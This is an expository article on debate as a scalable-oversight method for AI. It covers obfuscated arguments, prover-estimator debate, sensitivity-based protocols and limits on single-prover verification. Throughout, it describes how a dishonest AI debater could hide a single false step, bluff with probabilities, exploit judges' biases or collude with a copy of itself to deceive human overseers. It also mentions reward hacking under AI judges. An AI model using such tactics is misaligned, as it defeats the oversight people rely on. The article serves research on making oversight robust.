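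A better protocol can't remove this difficulty in general. In 2026, Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for protocols that use human judgement only as a black box. It implies that when any single false step makes an argument fail, the number of queries needed to find the flaw grows in proportion to the number of steps. Far fewer queries are needed if a false conclusion requires many false steps. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false, 22 random checks would find one about 90% of the time.

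### Knowing the answer by another route

An honest server never has this problem, because it can compare its opponent's run of the program with its own. Barnes could make no such comparison in the debate about the pipes. The belief that both pipes squirt equally far came from the conservation of energy, while the dishonest argument was about pressure and speed, so knowing that the answer was wrong didn't show which step was wrong. Barnes was like a server that had been told the correct output but hadn't run the program.

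Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more questions than they can answer with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they trust those concepts partly because they have worked before. Even an honest debater may therefore have to present an argument that differs from the reasoning that led to the answer, and may not know that argument well enough to defend every step.

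AI models may have the same difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the training data and on the second half, and invite its opponent to dispute either claim. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule did on each example, so if it had failed on one half, neither could say which.

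### What debaters with limited computing power can support

Barnes and Christiano had known that real debaters would not have the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes. They had hoped that debaters would have clever ways to represent very long arguments and could unpack only the parts that mattered, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, they wrote, people can essentially trust only conclusions that could be verified with that debater's computing resources.

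Debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins, with a small chance of error. MA is therefore close to NP, but with a referee who can use randomness. It lies within PSPACE, and most complexity theorists expect it to be much smaller.

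Barnes and Christiano present this limit as an analogy and do not prove it, but the reasoning is simple. If no debater can point directly to the error, the judge needs some assurance that every step is correct. Both debaters could write out their complete arguments for a model trained to imitate a human checker to read. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, a limit the 2023 protocols share.

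Debate could therefore still help people overseeing AI to verify arguments too long to read, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, or would still hold despite a few errors. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Separate oracles for people and models

The human-judgement oracle of 2023 cannot represent an obfuscated argument, because both debaters can predict the answer to every question a step raises. In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* added a second oracle for what the AI models know. Both oracles can now answer yes, no or "I don't know". The models' oracle can answer every question the human one can, and some others. The 2024 setup also assumes that a known program can break down any question to the models' oracle into a longer series of steps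 that people can judge.

The debaters can then repeatedly expand only the disputed step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 smaller steps, and each of those into 1,000 more. Alice writes 3,000 steps instead of a billion, as long as Bob always picks a false step to expand. But Alice can build her transcript from questions to which the models' oracle answers "I don't know", and claim to know the answers anyway. If exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong, neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob must then have every step expanded, so the debate is no shorter than the fully expanded argument.

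The factoring problem shows that Alice can do this in almost no time. She divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and states that none contains a factor. She and Bob both know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but finding the interval with the factor is as hard as breaking the code.

### Problems with planted solutions

If Bob can't show which of Alice's answers is false, he might still show that she can't answer questions of that kind. In the factoring example, he picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can make this new question the subject of the debate and use his primes to prove the error. If the copy gets it right, he has to attack a step in Alice's original transcript.

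*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives two conditions for this method to work. Bob must be able to create related problems together with their solutions, and Alice must be unable to tell them from problems that come up in real debates. Otherwise, she could honestly say "I don't know" to the planted problems and keep bluffing about the others.

The first condition fails for some problems. In one kind of hash puzzle, Alice gets a random string and has to find a second string such that the hash of the two together starts with many zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because finding any such pair is as hard for him as for her. If the puzzle instead gives a hash and asks for an input that produces it, Bob is free to choose the output, so he can pick an input first and calculate its hash.

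A reader of the post also objected that a fresh copy could answer "I don't know", which would not prove that Alice was lying about the original problem. The reply conceded that the protocol would need some way to establish that the two problems were equally difficult, and that nobody yet knew how to formalise this. It also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, probably prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and which requires arguments to be stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, names obfuscated arguments as the primary way debate could fail to match a full human-checkable process. It relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this.

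### Richard Ngo's reply

In January 2021, a few weeks after Barnes and Christiano published their results, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the results were not very discouraging. The physics questions are designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a problem in one way often can't assess a different approach. Ngo concluded that confusing arguments about these questions are weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly, and suggested that experts might need only a few weeks' practice to refute such arguments.

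This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since the team had not systematically shown its arguments to other experts. Later experiments also support debate in subjects in which AI models do well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trained language models on mathematics problems. When a single model was trained to earn high ratings from an AI judge, the ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), tested code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent, as long as the judge was above a certain level of ability.

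These results show that debate can improve accuracy, but they don't show that a debater who deliberately built obfuscated arguments would fail. Thorough knowledge is also not always enough, since two debaters could know everything in the textbooks about prime numbers and still be unable to factor RSA-2048. Practice might also help the dishonest side. Barnes suspected that people are not naturally good at building obfuscated arguments and that AI models might be better at it.

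Ngo's second point was that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. According to Ngo, people argued for thousands of years with little progress outside mathematics, then advanced quickly once they began testing predictions. A test would settle the question about the ice cube, but testing is less useful if a model recommends a plan whose harmful effects would appear only after people had carried it out. Some checking can also be worse than none, judging by the title of *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an experiment in which an honest model debated a dishonest one.

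Finally, Ngo thought that Barnes and Christiano expected too much in wanting debate to reveal everything a model knows, since even cooperative people can't explain all of their own knowledge. Debate was already known to fail on some problems, such as breaking cryptographic functions, but a method that reliably revealed part of a model's knowledge would still be valuable.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, and it is compatible with the MA limit because many useful conclusions have proofs short enough to write out. But a judge who wants to rely on debate for some questions has to know which ones. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell a long, fragile honest argument from a dishonest one, and a dishonest debater can make such an argument whenever it helps.

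## Theorems on arguments that tolerate small errors

In an obfuscated argument, a single hidden false step is enough to invalidate the whole argument. If an argument can tolerate a few false steps, reaching a false conclusion takes many of them, and they are harder to hide. Two protocols use this. Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, lets Bob answer with probabilities when he cannot locate the error. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 lets him reject fragile arguments and check sturdier ones at random.

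### Probabilities in place of accusations

In earlier recursive debates, Alice split her claim into sub-claims, and Bob had to pick a false one. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to find Bob's mistakes instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that her answer is right, and Alice says whether his figure is too low, too high or about right.
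2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule connects them to the claim, for example that the claim is true if most of them are.
3. Bob states a probability for each sub-claim.
4. The referee works out what these probabilities imply for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
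5. Alice picks one sub-claim, says whether Bob's figure for it is too low, too high or about right, and splits it in turn.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge rules on the last sub-claim, and the referee compares the ruling with Bob's figure.

Alice scores nothing in a round if she said "about right", and Bob's score is always the negative of hers. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so one late success can outweigh all her earlier losses. She also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the closer Bob's first figure is to her answer. Without this reward, she would gain nothing by being right if Bob made no mistakes.

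Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves exam results, and Bob puts the probability at 50%. She says this is too low and offers three trials, at least two of which must be sound for the claim to hold. If Bob gives each trial an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least two are sound is 97.2%. By his own account, his first figure was 47.2 percentage points too low, so Alice gains 0.472 of the round's stake. Bob could stay consistent by giving each trial 50%, but then Alice picks a trial, says that 50% is too low, and argues about its details until the judge has to rule on one of them.

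### Why a hidden error stops paying

In the factoring argument, Alice claims that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor of a large number. Bob knows that one of them contains the smallest factor, but not which. If he had to choose an interval, he would be right once in a thousand debates.

As an estimator, he can give each interval a 99.9% chance of being empty. If he treated the intervals as independent, there would be a 37% chance that all of them are empty, which contradicts what he knows. So he also states that exactly one interval contains the factor and that each is equally likely to be that one. His estimates then imply that Alice's claim is certainly false.

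Alice now has to pick an interval and say in which direction 99.9% is wrong. If she says "too low", she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains a thousandth of the stake each time. The other time, she loses 0.999 of the stake, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also averages zero. She could come out ahead on average only if she knew something about the factor's location that Bob's figures left out.

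For other arguments, Bob may have no such simple formula, but the soundness proof shows that suitable probabilities always exist. They need not be accurate, as long as Alice cannot tell true answers from random answers drawn according to them. The proof starts by giving every combination of answers equal probability. Whenever some test within Alice's abilities detects a difference from the truth, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce that difference. A standard optimisation theorem limits the number of adjustments, so Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice.

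Nobody can run this construction, because every adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him. The limit on his size also grows with 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and a trillion for twenty. The general theorem is therefore useful only for splits into a few sub-claims, though Bob may have an easy strategy in special cases such as the 1,000 intervals.

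### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected. In the original protocol, Bob gave the probability that each sub-claim was true, one sub-claim at a time. After each, the referee randomly drew "true" with that probability and "false" otherwise, and Bob's next probability was conditional on the draws so far. If Alice picked a sub-claim, the debate continued with this conditional probability, but the proof requires the marginal probability, which is the chance that the sub-claim is true averaged over the possible draws.

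The difference matters even with two intervals, each equally likely to contain the smallest factor. Bob gives a 50% chance that the lower interval is empty. If the referee draws "true", the factor must be in the upper interval, so Bob gives a 0% chance that the upper one is empty. But the referee drew that answer at random, and the upper interval is still empty half the time. Alice challenges Bob's 0% estimate as "too low". She gains the whole stake if the upper interval is empty and loses nothing if it isn't. If the referee draws "false", Bob gives a 100% chance that the upper interval is empty, and Alice says "too high".

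Alice gains half the stake on average without knowing where the factor is, even though the protocol was meant to make this kind of bluff worthless. With marginal probabilities, Bob assigns the upper interval a probability of 50% regardless of the draw, so her gains and losses cancel out.

### What an honest Alice needs

Bob can also bluff. Suppose Alice's claim is true only if 100 sub-claims are all true, and they are. Bob says the claim has no chance of being true. To stay consistent, he says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks, she can expose only that small error, and Bob can make it smaller still when that sub-claim is split in turn.

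This doesn't work if the claim needs only a majority of the 100 sub-claims to be true. To deny the claim consistently, Bob has to say that at least 50 of them are false, so he must give at least one a probability of 50% or less, and Alice picks that one.

An argument that prevents this kind of dilution is called stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only small errors in the probability of the claim. In the first version of the protocol, this meant that if every sub-claim's probability is off by less than *ε*, the claim's probability must be off by less than *ρε*, where *ρ* is less than 1. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who is 90% sure of each sub-claim should be about 95% sure of the claim. The three caffeine trials have this property, but two independent sub-claims that must both hold do not, because 90% for each gives only 81% for the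 claim.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument has a stable version if enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement it rests on. They construct the stable version using majority votes, as John von Neumann did in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The amount of evidence needed grows quickly with the number of levels of voting. With five levels of three-way votes, each original judgement needs 3^5 = 243 independent pieces of evidence.

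Independence is also hard to establish. Ten caffeine trials might all use the same badly designed exam, and asking raters about each trial separately would not reveal that the trials share this flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

### Guarantees on average

The completeness guarantee says that if Alice has a stable argument for the truth and can answer all of its sub-claims correctly, she earns at least a small positive reward, whatever Bob does. If he misstates the probability of her claim, she follows his largest error down the tree. Eventually, either Bob contradicts his earlier figures by giving roughly accurate ones, or the judge contradicts him. The stakes rise along the way, so Alice gains more from the contradiction than she has lost.

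Soundness holds on average over a range of questions. For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size keeps her average reward low if she often answers wrongly. Like a weather forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, this Bob is reliable on average but can be wrong in a particular case, so a dishonest Alice may win on a single question by luck.

Together, the two guarantees imply that Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly at any Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. The first version put her share of correct answers above 1 − 4*ε*, or 96% if *ε* is 1%. Bob's reply depends on which of his errors Alice can detect, so he may need a new strategy whenever hers changes, and training would have to let him adapt each time.

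The reward for honesty is also small. In the first version, it was about 1/*n* for a question of *n* bits, so a 1,000-bit question would need on the order of a thousand debates to produce a useful training signal. Ordinary recursive debate with randomly picked sub-claims could need a number of debates proportional to the length of the full argument, which may be a high power of *n*.

### True claims that lose

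Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the assumption as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". An honest Alice may gain as little from an unstable argument as a dishonest Alice does. Barnes, who had led the experiments with physics questions, pointed out in a reply that the original definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. That includes a mathematical proof in which every line must be right and a contract that is safe only if every clause is safe.

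Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate obfuscation with a programmer who submits all the code for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where. Bob can answer a false claim that the code has no bugs by spreading his doubts over its parts. But he can do the same when the code has no bugs, and then an honest Alice who can only argue that every part is correct has no large error to attack.

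The theorem requires that Alice can answer a stable argument's sub-claims, since the argument is no help to her otherwise. Irving explained in a reply that algebraic methods can rewrite a problem to have any amount of redundant evidence, but Alice would usually have no way to calculate the answers. So if she does badly in training, her answers may still be right, but she may lack a stable argument that she knows how to defend.

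### Rejecting fragile arguments

The protocol of Li and colleagues replaces the estimates with a test and a random choice. Alice answers the question, splits it into *q* sub-claims, and says whether each is true or false. These values must imply her answer under the agreed rule. Bob then calculates how sensitive the rule is to errors in the values. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice must defend the value she gave it by splitting it in the same way. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

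Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, and his chance of picking a wrongly counted paper is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

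Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that exactly 50 support the claim. If she is wrong about one of those 50, she loses the majority. Checking one of them at random finds the error only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if she was right about every paper.

### Fractional block sensitivity

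The test needs a measure of sensitivity that works for any rule. Given Alice's values, call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of its values at once changes the rule's outcome. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total of weights *w*(*B*), one for each sensitive block *B*, subject to two conditions:

- every *w*(*B*) is at least 0;
- for every sub-claim *i*, the weights of the sensitive blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

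This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the quantity to maximise and all the conditions are sums. The total is large if there are many sensitive blocks that hardly overlap. A liar can then choose a block at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and each sub-claim will rarely be false. If the sensitivity is *ρ*, the liar can keep every sub-claim's chance of being false down to 1/*ρ*, but no lower. For the 100 sub-claims that must all hold, the sensitivity is 100, which is why Bob could deny the claim with errors of only one percentage point.

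Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0 and minimises the total weight, *ρ*, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/*ρ*. If Alice's answer is wrong but follows from her stated values under the rule, the sub-claims she has misstated form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

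With 66 papers out of 99, if Alice's claim is false, she must have misstated at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows in the same proportion. The table compares this rule with others for 99 sub-claims.

| The claim is true if | Alice says | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false value |
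|---|---|---|---|
| a majority are true | all 99 are true | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| a majority are true | 66 are true | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| a majority are true | 50 are true | 50 | at least 2% |
| all are true | all 99 are true | 99 | at least 1% |
| at least one is true | only one is true | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the claim depends entirely on a single sub-claim, but the sensitivity is as low as possible because Bob knows which sub-claim to check. An argument can therefore rest on one decisive piece of evidence if everyone can see which piece it is.

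Taking a vote on each step can raise the sensitivity. If ten steps must all be true, the sensitivity is 10. If three studies vote on each step, a liar needs false values for two studies on the same step. Bob then has 30 studies to choose from, so his chance of picking a false one is 2 in 30 and the sensitivity rises to 15. The 2025 result on independent evidence avoided this increase because its original definition of stability kept each probability close to the truth regardless of the draws for the others. Fractional block sensitivity also allows for a liar who coordinates the errors.

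Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, trace the measure to work by Tal and, independently, by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals the number of values a randomised referee must read to check an untrusted proof, a quantity Scott Aaronson had introduced earlier. *How to Avoid Debate* relies on a special case of low sensitivity in its work on a single prover.

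Bob can calculate the sensitivity without knowing whether any sub-claim is true, but the calculation may still be long. With *q* sub-claims, there can be almost 2^*q* sensitive blocks. The solution is easy to find for a majority vote because all papers count equally, but an irregular rule may have no such shortcut.

### Five levels of 99 papers

At each level, a false value leads to another false value with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Over *d* levels, the chance of exposing a dishonest Alice is therefore at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. For example, if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, an argument with five levels has 99^5 sub-claims at the lowest level, about 9.5 billion. With a sensitivity of 4, the chance of exposing Alice is still at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024.

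A dishonest Alice can thus win almost every debate. Repeating the debate solves this, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. About 4,700 debates expose a false answer with 99% probability, and the judge answers one question in each.

These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge were wrong about 1% of questions, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, so a single loss would not show that she was dishonest. A dishonest Alice might lose only four or five more. Unless several raters decide each question, the judge's error rate has to be well below 1 in 1,024 for the difference to be clear.

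### Honesty as the best strategy in every case

A strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is dominant for both debaters. If Alice's answer is true and she has a low-sensitivity argument that she can defend at every level, she always wins by giving it. If her answer is false, Bob has at least the stated chance of exposing her on that question, and he uses the same procedure against every Alice. The guarantee therefore holds in the worst case, not just on average, and Bob doesn't need to learn a new strategy each time Alice changes during training. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

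The 2026 protocol also removes an assumption about the debaters' abilities. A reader of the 2025 announcement asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could, and that a stronger Alice might make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. A stronger Alice has no such advantage in the 2026 protocol, because Bob's random choice doesn't depend on what he knows about the sub-claims.

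The guarantee for Alice still requires a suitable argument. If the only argument for the true answer is fragile, she loses immediately by giving it. She might do better in a single debate by defending the false answer with an argument that looks sturdy, which could succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Repeated debates would expose that argument too, so she needs a way to decline the question without penalty.

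### A limit for every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker. The checker sees Alice's whole argument tree, may question her as much as it likes, and makes *m* queries to the human-judgement oracle. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, then to be wrong with probability at most *e* the checker needs

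*m* ≥ (1 − 2*e*) × *ρ*^*d*.

For a sensitivity of 4, five levels and 90% accuracy, this is at least 820 queries. The protocol needs about 2,400 debates to expose a false answer with 90% probability, which is at most three times the best possible number.

The proof compares two imaginary groups of raters whose answers imply opposite conclusions. The groups are constructed to agree on most questions and differ only on ones the checker is unlikely to ask. Until the checker asks one of these, it cannot distinguish the groups. This works only if all the questions at the lowest level are different and an answer to one gives no information about the others.

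The bound counts Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the judge's questions, so it limits the total work of checking, not just human time. In the 2023 transcript protocol, people answer only one question because Bob has already gone through the whole argument.

For an argument in which all 99 sub-claims must hold at each of five levels, the bound is on the order of 9.5 billion queries. Better debating rules won't change that as long as human judgement remains a black box. Shamir's theorem shows how much a referee can gain from seeing a computation's inner workings, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. A weaker assumption might be enough. For example, if raters were known to treat similarly worded contract clauses alike, one answer could settle many questions.

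### How much this settles about obfuscation

In a reply to the 2025 announcement, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. Barnes argued that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original experiments, and found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the accompanying paper's title a bit misleading.

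Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, asked whether Barnes had already understood that obfuscation threatens only completeness. If so, the result might still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that this had always been the point. A judge can avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is doing this without also ignoring honest arguments.

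The objection holds for the physics debates. If nearly all of the claims in the honest arguments had to be true, both new protocols would reject those arguments along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that their work doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. The 2026 lower bound strengthens the objection, since it rules out a better black-box protocol for fragile arguments.

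The theorems clarify the judge's position. Whenever the debaters agree on how the sub-claims combine, fractional block sensitivity shows which arguments are too fragile to trust and how much work it takes to check the rest.

Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is a protocol that detects when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch of an argument contains a flaw. They would know this for a proof about a primality test, but not for the factoring argument. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments on subjects the debaters understand this well. To get past the lower bound, it would have to use the debaters' own understanding as well as queries about human judgement.

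The other hope is that obfuscation will rarely matter in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be difficult to build for arbitrary claims, or debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for anything they know. The honest side in the physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Barnes thinks cases where a debater knows something but has no short, stable argument for it are easy to find but may be uncommon. One such case, from Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations. It may translate well and still have no compact argument that a particular translation is right.

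Charlie Steiner, another reader, raised a problem that remains even when arguments are stable. If people systematically rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable, Alice can word her sub-claims to exploit this. Bob then loses points either for contradicting the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that this was a big issue and that such a bias could make the conclusion wrong even if people checked every branch of the argument.

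How often stable arguments exist is an empirical question. Irving thought that later studies of scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Pfau suggested having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could respond with a different correct proof, and the honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence of a proof's naturalness would look like.

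## Theorems on whether two provers are needed

Debate requires a second model and the hope that at least one of the two is honest. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proof), shows that a referee can decide every problem in PSPACE by questioning one prover. Its proof doesn't let us drop the second model when the computation includes human judgement, because it requires a formula for every step and nobody has one for human judgement.

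### One prover and a random point

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the usual results when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, and they also have values for other numbers, such as 37.

Suppose the prover has to count how many of the four combinations of *x* and *y* make "*x* or *y*" true. The correct count is three, but the prover claims four. Both sides do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

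1. The prover sends a formula in *x* for the count, having already added up the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The honest formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2, a total of 3. To reach four, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The referee picks a random *x*, say 37. The false formula gives 75 and the honest one 38. They agree only at *x* = 0, so the lie has a 1 in 101 chance of going unnoticed here.
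3. The prover must now defend 75 as the total over *y* when *x* is 37. The honest formula is 37 − 36*y*, which adds up to 38, so the prover sends another false one, such as 37 + *y*.
4. The referee picks a random *y*, say 80, and evaluates "*x* or *y*" at *x* = 37 and *y* = 80 itself. It gets 86, the prover's formula gives 16, and the referee rejects the claim.

With *n* variables, the same procedure checks a sum over 2^*n* combinations in *n* rounds. The proof of Shamir's theorem also has to handle "there exists" and "for every", which requires extra steps to keep the formulas short.

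### When a step is a question to a person

The referee did the last calculation without help. Suppose the formula instead contains a question to raters about whether a given caffeine study has a clear flaw. There are four studies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Raters can answer for any of them, but not for (37, 80), because no study has that number.

A polynomial can match the raters' answers on all four studies, but its value at (37, 80) is a weighted sum of all four answers. With 100-bit questions, the sum would involve 2^100 answers. The referee cannot collect them all or check a total that the prover supplies.

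Bisection avoids the problem because it ends with an ordinary question about one study. A result relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not.

In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost all oracles. If a coin toss determines the oracle's answer to each question, then with probability 1 PSPACE contains a problem that a referee with a single prover cannot decide.

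Their example is deciding whether an odd number of *n*-bit questions have the answer yes. A machine can ask all 2^*n* questions and remember only whether the count so far is odd. For *n* = 100, there are about 10^30 questions, and a referee might have time to ask a million. Changing any one answer changes the correct verdict, but a dishonest prover can respond as if it had not changed. The referee can detect this only by asking that question, and for a typical question the chance of this is below 1 in 10^24.

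Chang and colleagues extended the result to several provers who cannot talk to one another. They also found a variant of IP that equals PSPACE for every oracle. In this variant, the referee only has to be right more than half the time, and the margin may be too small to be of practical use.

The paper's title refers to a conjecture that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds when there is no oracle. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample, since it is true without an oracle but false for almost all oracles. This also shows that results about random oracles may not hold in other settings. Human judgements, unlike a random oracle, have many patterns, but the single-prover proof fails for them because nobody can express those patterns as a formula.

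### A rule of thumb for AI safety

According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The table shows what is lost under this requirement for three classes of problems.

| Class | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
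| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but cannot communicate during questioning | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

RE contains every problem for which a computer would eventually confirm a "yes" answer. Its row is mostly a curiosity, because no real computer has unlimited memory. In the NEXP row, assuming that the provers compete is much stronger than assuming that they can't communicate, because they must be true rivals who play optimally.

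The rule applies when the referee relies on people or something equally opaque. If an algorithm can do the checking, methods that don't relativise are available and often more powerful. *How to Avoid Debate* cites work on "self-proving" models, which learn to give both an answer and an interactive proof of it. Someone may also find a way to use non-relativising methods with human judges. A result that relativises is not necessarily useful, since a single oracle for human judgement does not capture what the models themselves cannot work out.

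### A limit for a single prover

The problem from 1994 involves exponentially many queries, far more than any real program could make. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a similar limit for programs that people could run. For some programs of *t* steps that query a random oracle, a referee with one prover has to make a number of queries proportional to *t*, about as many as it would need to run the program itself. The limit holds even if the referee and prover can talk over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

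For example, a program might ask raters 1,000 questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, when the referee can ask only 100 of them. A dishonest prover picks one of the 1,000 answers at random, pretends it is the opposite, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. The result it reports is wrong, but the referee asks about the altered answer at most 10% of the time. If the referee always accepts an honest prover, it accepts this false result at least 90% of the time. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because this lie takes hardly more work than telling the truth.

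If an honest rival pointed out the false answer, as in the 2023 transcript protocol, the raters would need to answer only that one question.

The dishonest prover succeeds because it can change one answer without changing the others, and that one change alters the result. A single prover may therefore be enough if the result stays correct when some answers are wrong, or if the answers constrain each other mathematically.

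### Computations that tolerate errors

Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi studied both cases in *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026). They object that debate assumes the two sides are equally able and one is truthful, and they add that both models need proper incentives to debate. The objection about ability has since become somewhat weaker, because a stronger Alice has no advantage in the protocol of Li and colleagues. The objection about truthfulness still holds, because two copies of a model with the same reason to deceive the referee may never disagree.

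A computation is *ε*-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. This is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. Chen, Kalai and Xi defend the robustness assumption much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended the *K*-Lipschitz condition, by arguing that an output would mean little if a few human mistakes could change it.

Their simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography:

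1. The prover runs the program and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the referee the root of a hash tree over the list, so it cannot change the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, using the answers on this list, asks the listed questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The referee picks 2/*ε* entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the referee puts those questions to the oracle.

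Suppose the program asks 10,000 questions and its output stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong. A false output then requires more than 100 false entries. If the referee checks 200 entries, the chance that it misses all the false ones is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. The theorem guarantees only that the total error is at most one half, which leaves a wide margin for error from the cryptography. With 459 checks this chance falls below 1%, and with 1,375 it falls below one in a million, even if the program asks ten million questions.

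Chen, Kalai and Xi also give two protocols that work against provers with unlimited computing power. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the number of checks is a constant times *σ*/*ε*, where *ε* is the robustness and the chance of error is at most 2^−*σ*. For 1% robustness and a chance of error below one in a thousand, the number of checks is that constant times 1,000.

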